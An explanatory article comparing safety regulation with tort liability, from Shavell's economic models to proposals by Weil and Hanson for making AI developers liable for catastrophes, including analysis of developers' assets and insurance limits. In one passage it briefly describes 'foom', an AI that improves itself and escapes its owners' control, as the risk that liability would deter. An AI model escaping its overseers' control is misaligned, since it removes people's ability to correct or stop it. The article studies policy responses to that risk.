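# Regulation before harm or liability after it for catastrophic AI risks

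## What is the choice between rules before harm and lawsuits after it?

Ex ante regulation and ex post liability are two ways for a society to control activities that can hurt people. Ex ante regulation is public control before harm occurs, through safety standards, licences, audits, or bans. Ex post liability is a legal duty to pay for harm after it occurs, which victims enforce through lawsuits. For example, a hotel faces ex ante regulation if it must install sprinklers before it opens, and it can also face ex post liability if it must compensate its guests after a fire.

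In *Liability for Accidents*, the Harvard economist Steven Shavell (2005) describes regulation and liability as the main tools societies use against risky activities. He traces the economic study of liability to two legal scholars of the early 1970s, Guido Calabresi and Richard Posner. In 2023, people who feared that advanced AI could kill millions, or everyone, began to apply the comparison to AI, arguing over whether the law should stop companies from building dangerous systems or make them pay for the damage.

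### Externality, care and fault

Suppose a quarry firm blasts rock near a village. The firm and its customers both gain from the stone. The villagers gain nothing, and flying rock may damage some of their homes. Economists call this cost an externality because it falls on third parties. The price of the stone doesn't include it, so a firm that considers only its own profits will blast too often and too carelessly. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, the law professor Gabriel Weil said that AI can create the same problem when a company sells a model, a customer uses it, and someone outside the deal gets hurt.

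The quarry firm has two ways to make the village safer. It can take more care, which means any spending or effort that lowers the chance or size of an accident, such as heavier blasting mats, a siren or a wider cordon. Or it can cut its activity level by blasting less often. Weighing either option against the danger requires an estimate of the expected harm, which is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance of doing $1 million of damage is an expected harm of $10,000.

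Tort law covers civil wrongs, other than broken contracts, for which one private party can sue another. It has two basic rules. Under negligence, a firm is liable for harm it caused only if it took less than reasonable care. Under strict liability, it is liable however careful it was. Negligence governs most accidents, including car crashes. Courts reserve strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities. Shavell's dictionary entry *Liability for Accidents* (2008) gives the example of explosives, and Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024) gives the example of a neighbour's pet tiger.

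A villager who wins in court receives compensatory damages, which equal the harm. The court may add punitive damages to punish the firm or strengthen deterrence. The economic argument for adding them is that some injurers escape liability. If villagers trace the debris and sue only half the time, a firm that pays damages equal to the harm whenever it loses will pay, on average, for half the harm it causes. Doubling the damages makes its average payment equal to the harm. In Shavell's notation, the right award is h/q, where h is the harm and q is the probability of liability.

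### A firm that pays for all the harm it causes

Under strict liability, nobody has to tell the firm how careful to be. In an invented example, an accident on a single blasting job would do $1 million of damage, and the firm can choose among four levels of care.

| Spending on care | Chance of an accident | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 4% | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| $5,000 | 2% | $20,000 | $25,000 |
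| $10,000 | 1.2% | $12,000 | $22,000 |
| $20,000 | 0.8% | $8,000 | $28,000 |

A firm that expects to pay the whole $1 million spends $10,000 on care, because that gives the smallest total. Going from $5,000 to $10,000 costs it $5,000 and cuts the expected bill by $8,000, while the next step would cost another $10,000 and save only $4,000. The last column is also the total cost to everybody, villagers included, so the cheapest choice for the firm is the cheapest for society. More generally, if x is spending on care, p(x) is the chance of an accident and h is the harm, society wants the smallest value of x + p(x)h, and strict liability makes the firm pay exactly that sum. Shavell credits the proof to J. P. Brown, in 1973. The proof assumes that the firm cares about average costs and not about their spread, and that it has the $1 million.

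Negligence leads the firm to take the same amount of care. If the court sets reasonable care at $10,000, a firm that spends $10,000 owes nothing after an accident, so its total cost is $10,000. A firm that spends only $5,000 is liable and faces a total cost of $25,000, so it will spend the extra money. But the court needs to know every row of the table to set the standard, and it also needs to find out what the firm did. Under strict liability, it only needs to measure the damage.

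The two rules differ in how much blasting they allow. Suppose the job is worth $15,000 before safety costs. Its full cost is $22,000, so society is better off without it. A strictly liable firm would lose $7,000, so it turns the job down. Under the negligence rule, a firm that buys its mats owes nothing for accidents, so it takes the job and makes $5,000.

Courts seldom ask whether the blasting was worth doing at all, though in principle they could. Weil gives the example of an SUV driver who runs someone over. The court asks whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Weil expects courts to treat AI developers the same way under negligence. They would check whether the company ran the standard tests, but not whether it should have trained and released the system at all.

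### Who acts, and when

Negligence and strict liability apply only after an accident, but other legal instruments can apply earlier. *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (Shavell, 1993) classifies these instruments by when the law intervenes, the type of sanction, and who takes the action. Shavell's later chapter, *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (2003), distinguishes three stages for intervention: before a dangerous act, after the act whether or not it causes harm, and after harm. The main instruments would apply to the quarry as follows.

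| Instrument | When it acts | Who starts it | At the quarry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence or ban | Before the act | The state | Without a permit, the firm may not blast |
| Safety standard | Before the act, or after it even if nobody is hurt | The state | An inspector penalises the firm for missing mats |
| Injunction | Before or after the act | A person at risk | A villager asks a court to stop the blasting |
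| Corrective tax | At the act, even if nobody is hurt | The state | The firm pays the expected harm of each job |
| Fine for harm | After harm | The state | The firm pays the treasury when rubble hits a house |
| Tort suit | After harm | The victim | The villager sues for the cost of the roof |

Licences, bans and standards are ex ante regulation in the ordinary sense, and tort suits are ex post liability. A corrective tax, or Pigouvian tax, falls between them because the state collects it before any harm occurs, but the firm still decides how careful to be. With the numbers above, a firm that spent $5,000 on care would owe $20,000 in tax, and a firm that spent $10,000 would owe $12,000, so the firm would choose the same level of care as under strict liability. However, the tax office must know the probabilities of harm in advance, while a court can examine damage that has already happened.

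That difficulty largely explains why the argument over AI is more about rules and lawsuits than taxes. Weil, who once advocated carbon taxes, told Filan why he would not copy them for AI. Every ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage, whoever emits it, so a government can tax each ton. But two AI systems of the same size may carry very different risks, depending on how much their makers spent on safety, and nobody can yet measure the difference reliably before release.

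### Three sizes of harm

The quarry's worst day costs $1 million, while the AI debate concerns events that are unlikely to follow from any particular system but would do enormous harm if they did. Expected harm puts such events on the same scale as ordinary accidents. In one example Weil gave Filan, a system has a one-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people, which amounts to 100 deaths on average. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive amounts to 8,000, not counting future generations.

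Vox reported on Weil's proposal on 7 February 2024 and put the expected cost of a one-in-a-million chance of extinction at $61.3 billion, which it described as a conservative estimate. Weil imagined a company with that same chance of destroying the world and a 50% chance of making $100 billion. The company's expected gain is $50 billion, which is less than the expected loss to the world on Vox's estimate, but a company that bears only a small part of that loss will go ahead.

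Whether liability can correct this depends on whether the company or its insurer has enough money to pay for the harm. Weil believed in April 2024 that the largest existing insurance policies covered around $10 billion. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, so Filan estimated that such a policy might cover 1,000 deaths but not 10,000. Weil accepted the order of magnitude and noted that courts tend to award somewhat less per death.

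Harms past that point exceed any firm's assets. A million deaths at $10 million each come to $10 trillion, a thousand times the $10 billion policy. The victims' families could sue and win, but the company would go bankrupt with most of the damages unpaid. It therefore has no financial reason to care whether its system might kill one million people or two, because it would go bankrupt either way. Nobody knows exactly how large a harm must be to have this effect. Weil's paper drew the line at $1 trillion, but he told Filan that courts should start from a lower figure and let companies show that they can insure more.

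No one could sue after human extinction, or after a catastrophe that people survived but the legal system did not. In this debate, a risk is called "uninsurable" if no court award for the harm could be collected, so the term covers both extinction and the million deaths. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from uninsurable catastrophes. If he is right, the result in the quarry table applies, as it stands, only to the smaller part of that harm.

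### How the argument reached AI

Calls to pause or shut down AI development are demands for control before harm. By April 2023 ten thousand people had signed a petition from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, for a six-month moratorium on AI progress. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, had gone further in Time magazine and called for an indefinite worldwide shutdown.

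The economist Robin Hanson answered them on 14 April 2023 in an essay for Quillette, *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* He mainly argued that the organisations that make AI systems, and their customers, bear most of the harm when those systems go wrong, and so have good reason to test them. He made an exception for failures that might hurt outsiders more than the makers, where he thought lawmakers should plausibly extend liability law and maybe require insurance. The exception took up one sentence of a long essay against the moratorium.

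Hanson developed the idea in a blog post, *Foom Liability* (2023), published by June of that year. "Foom" is slang for an AI that improves itself so fast that it escapes its owners' control before they act. Hanson was less worried about this than some, and he offered his plan as a compromise that would do a lot of good if the risk was high and impose little burden if it was low. He wanted strict liability, compulsory insurance, and extra damages for harms that resemble a foom. He chose strict liability because nobody can say how much care is enough to prevent a foom. Yudkowsky replied that such a regime could help if governments enforced it worldwide.

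In a post also titled *Foom Liability* (29 June 2023), the blogger at Bayesian Investor reported a first impression that the plan came close to a total ban on advanced AI. The blogger still preferred it to any likely pause, but guessed that liability would supply about a tenth of the ideal incentive. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that extinction would leave nobody with standing to sue, and thought it would be simpler for government to prevent the risky behaviour directly.

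In early 2024, Weil's paper developed the idea into a set of proposals for American law. Courts would treat the training and release of certain advanced systems as abnormally dangerous, like blasting, and apply strict liability. They would also award punitive damages against developers for catastrophes that nearly happened, and legislatures would require insurance. Vox pointed out that judges could adopt much of this without a new statute. When Filan interviewed Weil on 17 April 2024, Hanson's post was the only earlier such scheme he knew of.

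Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung then argued in Lawfare that tort law should mostly serve as a "gap-filler" until meaningful regulation exists. Weil (2024) disagreed in August, in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. He has kept to that position. According to the notice for a talk he gave on 27 February 2026, Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), he would argue for liability as the "central pillar" of AI governance. Weil accepts prescriptive rules as long as they do not displace lawsuits, so the two sides disagree about whether regulation or liability should be the main instrument.

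A stricter view is that only rules before harm can work, because no court would remain after the worst harm. Yudkowsky's reply to Hanson suggests that even people who want a shutdown need not dismiss liability. Weil, who favors liability, conceded to Filan that a system might look safe given everything anyone could know and then kill everyone, and that no policy short of an outright ban would solve that case.

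## When does economic theory favour liability, regulation or both?

Strict liability made the quarry firm careful because the firm expected to pay for all the damage it caused. Suppose instead that it owns only $400,000, and that villagers would successfully sue after only half of its accidents. An accident that does $1 million of damage would then cost the firm $200,000 on average. If the firm spends nothing on care, the chance of an accident is 4%, so its expected cost is $8,000. Spending $5,000 on care would raise its total expected cost to $9,000, and spending $10,000 would raise it to $12,400. So the firm spends nothing on care.

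A safety standard would force the firm to spend something on care, but the regulator has to know how much care this quarry needs. Much of the economic theory compares how regulation fails when the regulator doesn't know enough with how liability fails when injurers don't expect to pay.

### Shavell's four determinants

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, argued that the choice between liability and regulation depends on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether injurers could pay for the harm, whether they would be sued, and how much each system costs to run.

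The choice between liability and regulation depends partly on who knows more about the risk. Liability leaves decisions about care to the people who create the risk, so it works well when they know the most about it. Shavell's example is a man cutting down a tree in his backyard, where no public authority could say how likely the tree is to hit a neighbour's garage. Regulation needs less private knowledge when the danger is obvious, as when someone speeds past a school or drives explosives through a tunnel, or when the right precaution is easy to find out, as with pasteurising milk. An agency may know more than the firms if judging the risk takes medical or ecological expertise.

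The case for regulation is stronger when an injurer is "judgment-proof", meaning unable to pay in full what a court would award. A hotel fire or dam collapse can easily cause losses greater than the owner's wealth, and the owner gains nothing financially by preventing losses beyond that point. A standard that must be met before opening applies regardless of the owner's wealth. Liability insurance can make more money available for victims, though it may also change how careful the insured firm is.

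A low chance of being sued also favours regulation, even if the injurer is rich. A man with lung cancer may not be able to tell whether his workplace, medical X-rays or natural causes made him ill. The disease may take decades to appear, by which time the evidence is poor. Some harms are spread so thinly across many people that no single victim would find a lawsuit worthwhile.

Liability usually costs less to administer than regulation, because courts act only after an accident, while inspectors also have to check firms that will never hurt anyone. If care could prevent every accident, a liability system that induced such care would cost nothing to run. Regulators can reduce their costs by inspecting firms at random.

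Shavell thought these four determinants roughly explained what societies already do. People who run into each other at bus stops face lawsuits but little regulation, while nuclear plants and drug makers face heavy regulation. He called the match very approximate and noted that interest groups also shape regulation. Because he supported it with well-chosen examples rather than a count of industries, the match is better evidence that the theory is plausible than that existing laws are right.

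### The model

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, modelled the first three determinants mathematically and left out administrative costs. He published the model in 1984 as *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*. In it, many firms differ only in h, the harm each would cause in an accident. Each firm knows its own h, but the regulator knows only how h is distributed across firms.

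As at the quarry, the social aim is to minimise x + p(x)h at every firm, where x is spending on care and p(x) is the chance of an accident. Each extra dollar of care lowers that chance, but by less than the dollar before it. A firm should therefore keep spending until its last dollar prevents one dollar of expected harm. This happens when 1 = −p′(x)h, where p′(x) is the rate at which the chance of an accident changes as spending on care rises. Shavell calls this level of care x*(h). It rises with h, so firms whose accidents would do more harm should spend more.

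Now suppose that liability is the only control. Let q be the chance that a firm which causes harm faces a suit, and let y be its assets. The firm pays whichever is smaller, the harm or its assets, and only if someone sues. It chooses x to minimise:

x + p(x)·q·min(h, y)

The firm's enforceable liability is q·min(h, y), and the firm chooses its care as if this amount replaced h in the social formula. If suit is certain and the firm can pay in full, enforceable liability equals h and the firm takes the right amount of care. Otherwise it takes too little, because it chooses the care that would be right for a smaller harm. Once h exceeds y, the firm's care also stops rising with the size of the harm, as with the AI company that would go bankrupt whether its system killed one million people or two.

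The formula assumes strict liability. Under negligence, a firm that meets the court's standard avoids liability altogether, so it may still take full care when the chance of suit (q) and its assets (y) are a little too low for strict liability to make it do so. If either is low enough, the firm will take too little care under negligence as well.

If regulation is the only control, every firm must meet one standard, s, before it may operate. The regulator picks s to minimise s + p(s)E(h), where E(h) is the average harm across firms. The best standard, s*, is the right level of care for a firm that poses the average harm. It makes firms that pose less harm than average spend too much on care and lets firms that pose more spend too little. No firm spends more than the standard requires, because extra care would bring it no benefit.

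Regulation alone does better than liability alone if q or y is low enough. It also does better if the firms are similar enough for one standard to suit nearly all of them, unless liability already works perfectly. Otherwise, liability alone does better.

When regulation and liability are used together, firms must meet the regulatory standard and also pay for the harm they cause. Each firm takes the level of care the standard requires or the level liability alone would induce, whichever is higher. Relatively harmless firms therefore just meet the standard, while liability leads more dangerous ones to exceed it.

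The regulator can then set a lower standard, which saves money at harmless firms that were spending too much on care. Under regulation alone, a lower standard would also let the most dangerous firms take less care, but under joint use it does not affect firms that already exceed the standard for fear of lawsuits. The regulator therefore bases the standard on the average harm among the less dangerous firms, since they are the ones it binds.

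Shavell's final results cover every combination of assets and chance of suit:

- Liability alone is best if suit is certain and every firm can pay in full.
- Joint use is best if liability is somewhat weaker than that but still makes some firms exceed the standard.
- Regulation alone is best if q or y is so low that no firm would exceed the standard. Adding liability would then change nothing.

### Shavell's numbers

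Shavell illustrated the model with firms whose possible harms, h, run from $10,000 to $100,000 in steps of $1,000, with equal numbers of firms at each step. If a firm spends x dollars on care, the chance of an accident is p(x) = e^(−0.1x), so every extra $10 cuts it by about 63%. The right level of care is x*(h) = 10·ln(0.1h), which is $69.08 for the least dangerous firm and $92.10 for the most dangerous.

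The average harm is $55,000, so the best standard under regulation alone is 10·ln(5,500), or $86.12. At that level of care, a firm has one chance in 5,500 of causing an accident. Shavell calculated the best joint standard for three combinations of assets and chance of being sued. The cost columns below, calculated from his formulas for the same firms, show the average cost of care plus expected harm per firm.

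| Assets and chance of suit | Joint standard | Firms that the standard binds | Cost, liability alone | Cost, regulation alone | Cost, joint use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 and 90% | $70 | Harms below about $13,000 | $94.73 | $96.12 | $94.73 |
| $70,000 and 65% | $76 | Harms below about $31,000 | $96.17 | $96.12 | $96.04 |
| $60,000 and 50% | $86.12 | All | $99.44 | $96.12 | $96.12 |

If every firm took exactly the right care for its own level of harm, the average cost would be $94.62. Liability comes close to this when assets are $80,000 and the chance of suit is 90%. When assets fall to $60,000 and the chance of suit falls to 50%, liability leads no firm to spend more than about $80 on care, so the regulator has to go back to the $86.12 standard and lawsuits add nothing.

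Shavell wrote that liability alone also does better than the $86.12 standard in the middle case. Under his formulas, the standard actually does better by about five cents, a gap too small to affect his argument.

The gains from joint use are tiny in this example. With assets of $80,000 and a 90% chance of suit, adding the $70 standard to liability saves about a tenth of a cent per firm. Any real inspection would cost more than that, so administrative costs could easily reverse the result. With assets of $70,000 and a 65% chance of suit, joint use saves eight cents over regulation alone. Shavell chose these numbers as an illustration, and others could produce larger gains. But the theorem that joint use is best doesn't guarantee that the gain will cover the cost of a second system.

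In the middle case, the lower standard also leads the most dangerous firms to take less care. They ought to spend up to $92.10 on care. Regulation alone makes them spend $86.12, but under joint use they spend $84.23, the most that their enforceable liability can induce. Joint use still has the lowest average cost because it saves more at the harmless firms than it loses at the dangerous ones. The lower standard is therefore a poor guide for a regulator concerned mainly with the worst accidents.

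### When the regulator knows something the firms do not

In the basic model, firms know everything about their own risks. Shavell's extension splits the harm into two parts, h = h₁ + h₂. Each firm knows h₁, which depends on its own circumstances, but only the regulator knows h₂, which is the same for every firm. For example, factories might all use a chemical whose toxicity only a government laboratory understands. Shavell assumes that the regulator can't tell the firms what h₂ is, because technical information about risk is sometimes hard to convey.

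A liable firm now has to guess h₂. Its limited assets and the chance of escaping suit already lead it to take too little care. It takes even less if it guesses too low, while guessing too high offsets some of the shortfall. The regulator still can't tell the firms apart, but it can raise or lower the common standard to match the true h₂.

In the numerical version, h₁ ranges from $0 to $90,000, and h₂ is equally likely to be $0, $10,000 or $20,000. Each firm has $80,000 in assets, and the chance of suit is 90%. Firms can't observe h₂, so its true value doesn't affect their behaviour.

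| True value of h₂ | Standard under regulation alone | Joint standard |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $84.12 | $0 |
| $10,000 | $86.12 | $70 |
| $20,000 | $87.80 | $81 |

Liability alone does better than regulation alone here because the regulator's extra knowledge is small compared with what it can't see about each firm. The regulator can still be useful alongside liability. When the hidden danger is $20,000, it raises the joint standard to $81. When there is no hidden danger, it does better not to regulate at all, because worried firms already take more than enough care. If the hidden danger were much larger than the firms supposed, regulation alone would be best. Applying the model to advanced AI therefore depends heavily on how well regulators and firms understand its dangers.

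### Unpredictable courts

Shavell argues for using regulation and liability together because some firms can't pay for the harm they cause or may escape suit. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) also supports joint use, even when every firm can pay and faces suit, because firms don't know in advance how much care a court will consider reasonable under negligence.

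The firm then minimises C(x) + A(x)R(x), where C(x) is the cost of taking care x, A(x) is the expected cost of accidents and R(x) is the chance that a court finds that care inadequate. Extra care reduces the expected harm, but the firm counts that saving only to the extent that it expects to be liable, which on its own would lead to too little care. Extra care also makes a finding of negligence less likely. This benefits the firm but saves nothing for society, so it can lead the firm to take too much care.

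The quarry firm can illustrate both outcomes if we now assume that it has enough money to pay damages and is certain to be sued. The right amount to spend on care is still $10,000. If the firm is fairly sure what courts require, it might think that spending $10,000 gives it a 50% chance of meeting their standard and that spending $12,000 gives it a 95% chance. Suppose that the extra $2,000 also cuts the chance of an accident from 1.2% to 1.1%. Spending it lowers the firm's expected cost from $16,000 to $12,550, so the firm spends $2,000 too much.

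If courts are very unpredictable, the firm might put its chance of losing at 50% with $5,000 of care and 45% with $10,000. Its expected costs are then $15,000 and $15,400, so it spends $5,000 too little. In the 1987 working paper, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen gave genetic engineering as an example of a technology so new that courts could struggle to decide what precautions were appropriate. Firms also take too little care if extra care is expensive enough, or if they expect courts to be far too lenient.

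In the model, no court will accept less care than the regulator requires, so a regulatory minimum changes what firms expect from courts and leads them to take more care. This helps if they were taking too little, but does harm if fear of losing in court already had them taking too much. The best minimum is usually below the right level of care, because uncertainty about how courts will rule leads firms to take somewhat more care than the minimum.

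Kolstad and colleagues suggested using regulation alone when victims have no chance of winning a suit. As a possible example, they gave a harm that people suspect is catastrophic but that is too new for its consequences to be clear.

Their proof had a gap, which Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) pointed out in a comment under the same title. It multiplies the average cost of accidents by the chance of being found negligent, which is valid only if the two are unrelated. They may well be related, because a court that finds the danger large will also tend to demand more care. The proof works if damages equal the harm expected in advance and the chance of an accident doesn't depend on what the court later concludes.

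### Larger damages and unequal wealth

The economist Patrick Schmitz raised a broader objection in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Schmitz, 2000). He noted that the regulator in Kolstad's model could set the standard at exactly the right level, making liability unnecessary. He also objected that Shavell's case for joint use assumes courts never correct a repeated mistake. If only 65% of victims sue, courts can multiply each award by 1/0.65. This follows the h/q rule for punitive damages, which sets the award at the harm (h) divided by the probability of a suit (q).

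Schmitz proved that, with that correction and equally wealthy firms, using both instruments is never better than using the better one alone. When courts award h/q, enforceable liability becomes min(h, qy). Firms with harms up to qy then take exactly the right care, so a standard that binds any of them only makes them spend too much on care. Firms with harms above qy all take the same, insufficient level of care. A standard high enough to make them take more also binds every other firm, and liability then has no effect. Which instrument is better depends on the firms' wealth.

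In Shavell's middle case, where assets are $70,000 and the chance of suit is 65%, Schmitz's correction to damages lowers the average cost under liability alone to about $95.56. Combining regulation with liability for ordinary damages costs $96.04. Raising damages therefore reduces the cost more than adding a regulatory standard does, and it doesn't require an inspector. When assets are $60,000 and the chance of suit is 50%, the correction is not enough, and regulation alone remains best.

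Schmitz then restored the case for using regulation and liability together by assuming that firms differ in wealth. Some are too poor for liability to work well, while others are rich enough that liability would work better than regulation. If enough firms are poor, the best policy is to set a standard for everyone and keep liability as well. The standard controls the poor firms, and the threat of damages makes many of the rich ones take more care than it requires. This standard is again lower than it would be under regulation alone, because a high one would force some rich firms to spend too much on safety.

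A regulator that knew each firm's wealth would do even better by regulating only the poor firms and relying on liability for the rich ones. Schmitz thought this might violate equal protection, the principle that the law should treat people alike.

D'Antoni and Tabbach, in *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation*, give a reason to use liability and regulation together that doesn't depend on injurers' wealth. They find that a negligence rule alone is inefficient when money can't fully compensate the victim, as with death or serious injury, and potential victims can change how exposed they are. The best policy may then combine negligence with a safety standard.

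### A minimum standard can restore the effect of negligence

A low standard can sometimes lead a firm to take full care, as with the poor quarry firm from the start of this section. Its enforceable liability is $200,000. Under negligence, it can spend $10,000 on care and owe nothing, or spend nothing and expect to pay $8,000, so it spends nothing. If a regulator requires at least $7,000 of care, the chance of an accident falls to 1.6%. Doing only the minimum would then cost the firm $7,000 plus an expected 1.6% of $200,000, or $10,200 in total, so it spends the full $10,000 to avoid liability.

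*Soft Regulators, Tough Judges* (De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci, 2007) showed that a regulatory minimum below the court's standard can be enough to make firms meet that standard when they would gain from large violations of it but not from small ones. The regulator only has to rule out the large violations, so it can choose any minimum within a range and needs less information than a regulator working alone. It may not even need to enforce the minimum fully, because fear of being found negligent also encourages firms to comply.

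The argument fits the rule in most American courts that breaking a safety regulation without an excuse makes an injurer negligent, but obeying it doesn't prove that the injurer was careful enough. But the rule does little if the firm has so little to lose that, even after meeting the minimum, it would rather risk a lawsuit than take full care. With enforceable liability of only $100,000, the quarry firm would stop at $7,000.

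### Assumptions that matter for catastrophes

In most of the models, firms obey regulatory standards. Shavell thought that imperfect enforcement would not essentially change his analysis, and Schmitz assumed penalties high enough to secure compliance. Such a fine can be much smaller than the harm. If a firm saves $7,000 by ignoring a standard and has a 50% chance of inspection, any fine above $14,000 will make it comply, and even the poor quarry firm can pay that. But inspectors must be able to recognise a violation, and the regulator must be willing to act on what they find. If firms can hide their failings or win exemptions, regulation loses much of its advantage over liability.

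The models also leave out the activity level. Schmitz assumes every firm gains enough from its business to keep operating under any of the policies.

The models also assume that firms don't affect one another. In Schmitz's model, a firm's chance of causing an accident doesn't depend on how careful the others are, and none of the models includes a race to release a product first, as there may be among AI companies. The assumption matters even without a race. *Least-Cost Avoidance*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, studied accidents that either of two parties could prevent. It found that liability can leave both investing too little in safety, and that regulation can then do better.

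Finally, Shavell's model assumes that every firm is equally likely to be sued, however much harm it does. But nobody could sue after a catastrophe that destroyed the courts. Allowing for this, enforceable liability would rise with the harm up to the value of the firm's assets, stay level for larger harms, and drop to zero for the very worst. If a firm could cause only that worst kind of accident, the threat of a lawsuit would give it no reason to take care, and of the two instruments only regulation would have any effect. Real firms can cause accidents of many sizes, and care that prevents small ones may also prevent large ones. Shavell's model can't account for this because each firm in it can cause only one level of harm.

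## Could an AI developer pay for a catastrophe?

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, explained why liability works badly when injurers could cause more harm than they can pay for. Someone who owns $30,000 and owes a victim $100,000 can lose only the $30,000, so to that person the accident is no worse than one that did $30,000 of damage. Such an injurer takes too little care and engages in dangerous activities too often. Shavell imagined an electricity company with assets of $100 million that might build a nuclear plant. An accident could cause billions of dollars in losses, but the company weighs its expected profit against a loss of $100 million at most. It may therefore build a plant that society would be better off without, and then spend too little on running it safely.

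### A $10 trillion example

Shavell's formulas can show how large the problem might be for AI. The figures in this example are invented, and the arithmetic is not Shavell's. Suppose a developer owns $500 billion and could cause a catastrophe that does $10 trillion of harm, the earlier figure for a million deaths. The chance of a successful suit afterwards is 50%. If the developer spends x million dollars on care, the chance of the catastrophe is p(x) = e^(−0.1x).

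The developer's enforceable liability is half of $500 billion, or $250 billion. As in Shavell's numerical example, the best amount to spend is 10·ln(0.1L), where L is now the loss, in millions of dollars, that the decision-maker takes into account.

| | Best for society | Chosen by the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Loss taken into account | $10 trillion | $250 billion |
| Spending on care | $138 million | $101 million |
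| Chance of catastrophe | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 25,000 |
| Expected harm | $10 million | $400 million |
| Care plus expected harm | $148 million | $501 million |

The developer spends about a quarter less than it should, which makes the catastrophe 40 times more likely. The developer saves $37 million but adds $390 million to the expected harm.

The figure of 40 equals the ratio of the harm to the enforceable liability, $10 trillion to $250 billion, only because of the assumed function. If the chance of catastrophe were 1/(1 + x) instead, society would want the developer to spend about $3.2 billion on care, but it would spend $499 million, making the catastrophe about six times more likely than it should be. The loss to society would still be larger than in the first version, because the expected harm would be $20 billion. Nobody knows which curve, if either, describes a real AI company.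 The developer takes too little care under both, but the consequences differ widely.

A negligence rule can make a firm take full care when strict liability would not, but not here. Meeting the standard would cost the developer $138 million, while spending $101 million on care and risking a lawsuit would cost it about $111 million on average. It would meet the standard only if its enforceable liability were at least $3.7 trillion, which would require assets of $7.4 trillion if the chance of a suit were 50%.

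The activity problem appears when care can't make the risk small. Suppose that even the best precautions leave a 1% chance of the $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the developer expects to pay only $2.5 billion, so it goes ahead if the project would earn it $20 billion. A safety standard wouldn't prevent this. Shavell pointed out that a firm that meets such a standard still doesn't pay for the remaining harm, so it may engage in the activity too much. To stop the project, a regulator would have to refuse permission for it.

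For extinction, enforceable liability is zero, so the developer in this example spends nothing on care, and the assumed function makes the catastrophe certain. That certainty is unrealistic because developers also want to survive. Liability for smaller disasters might also help indirectly. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that work to prevent survivable catastrophes should also reduce the risk of extinction, to the extent that the two risks are correlated.

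### What developers own

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to disclose its finances when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The share sale was due to bring the company itself about $79.4 billion, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported, and a private sale to chip and cloud companies raised another $26 billion. These sums total about $237 billion, before subtracting any spending since September.

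Trout estimates that a single company can buy at most about $20 billion of insurance. He puts the combined surplus of American property and casualty insurers, meaning the money they hold beyond what they expect to owe, at around $1.1 trillion. At $10 million per death, the first sum would cover about 2,000 deaths and the second about 110,000.

| Source of money | Amount | Deaths it would cover |
|---|---|---|
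| Most insurance one company could buy | $20 billion | 2,000 |
| Anthropic's cash and short-term investments | $131.8 billion | About 13,000 |
| The same, plus the November share sales | About $237 billion | About 24,000 |
| Surplus of all American property and casualty insurers | About $1.1 trillion | 110,000 |
| Damages for a million deaths | $10 trillion | 1,000,000 |

In mid-2025, according to Trout, Google's parent company Alphabet and Meta each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars and similar annual revenues. Even $900 billion would cover only 90,000 deaths at $10 million each. OpenAI was in a weaker position financially. Trout described its assets as mostly intangible, and one report he cites estimated that it lost $5 billion in 2024. Its losses deepened while Anthropic made a small operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways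 from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*.

Victims might not receive all the money a developer holds. Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year. If it went bankrupt, its suppliers could claim alongside the victims. If the victims were owed $500 billion and the suppliers claimed the full $895.4 billion on equal terms, the $237 billion would pay 17 cents on the dollar, compared with 47 cents if the victims were the only creditors. The suppliers could probably resell much of the computing capacity, so their real claims would be smaller. Any lenders with collateral would collect first.

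Other assets lose much of their value when a company fails. Trout notes that smaller AI companies consist largely of algorithms, brands and staff. Court officials can't seize an engineer's knowledge, and non-compete clauses are void in California, so the engineer can join a rival.

Anthropic has acknowledged much of this to investors. In its registration statement, it refers to "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) and warns that the insurance industry as a whole may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident (National Law Review, *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*). Insurance has already failed to fully cover a much smaller bill, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Anthropic has also given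 indemnities, or promises to cover other parties' losses, with no upper limit.

### Why a valuation can't pay victims

At its offer price of $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion based on the shares then outstanding, or $1.5 trillion including employees' options and similar rights. Either figure is several times the money it holds. A valuation is what investors would pay for a claim on the company's future profits. That value belongs to the shareholders and isn't cash the company could use to compensate victims.

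A company can turn some of its valuation into cash by selling new shares. Trout thought in 2025 that Anthropic and OpenAI might pay a sudden $20 billion bill this way, provided their investors stayed calm. But investors won't buy shares to fund payments to victims unless they expect the company to be worth owning afterwards. If damages reached $10 trillion, nobody buying new shares could expect to get their money back.

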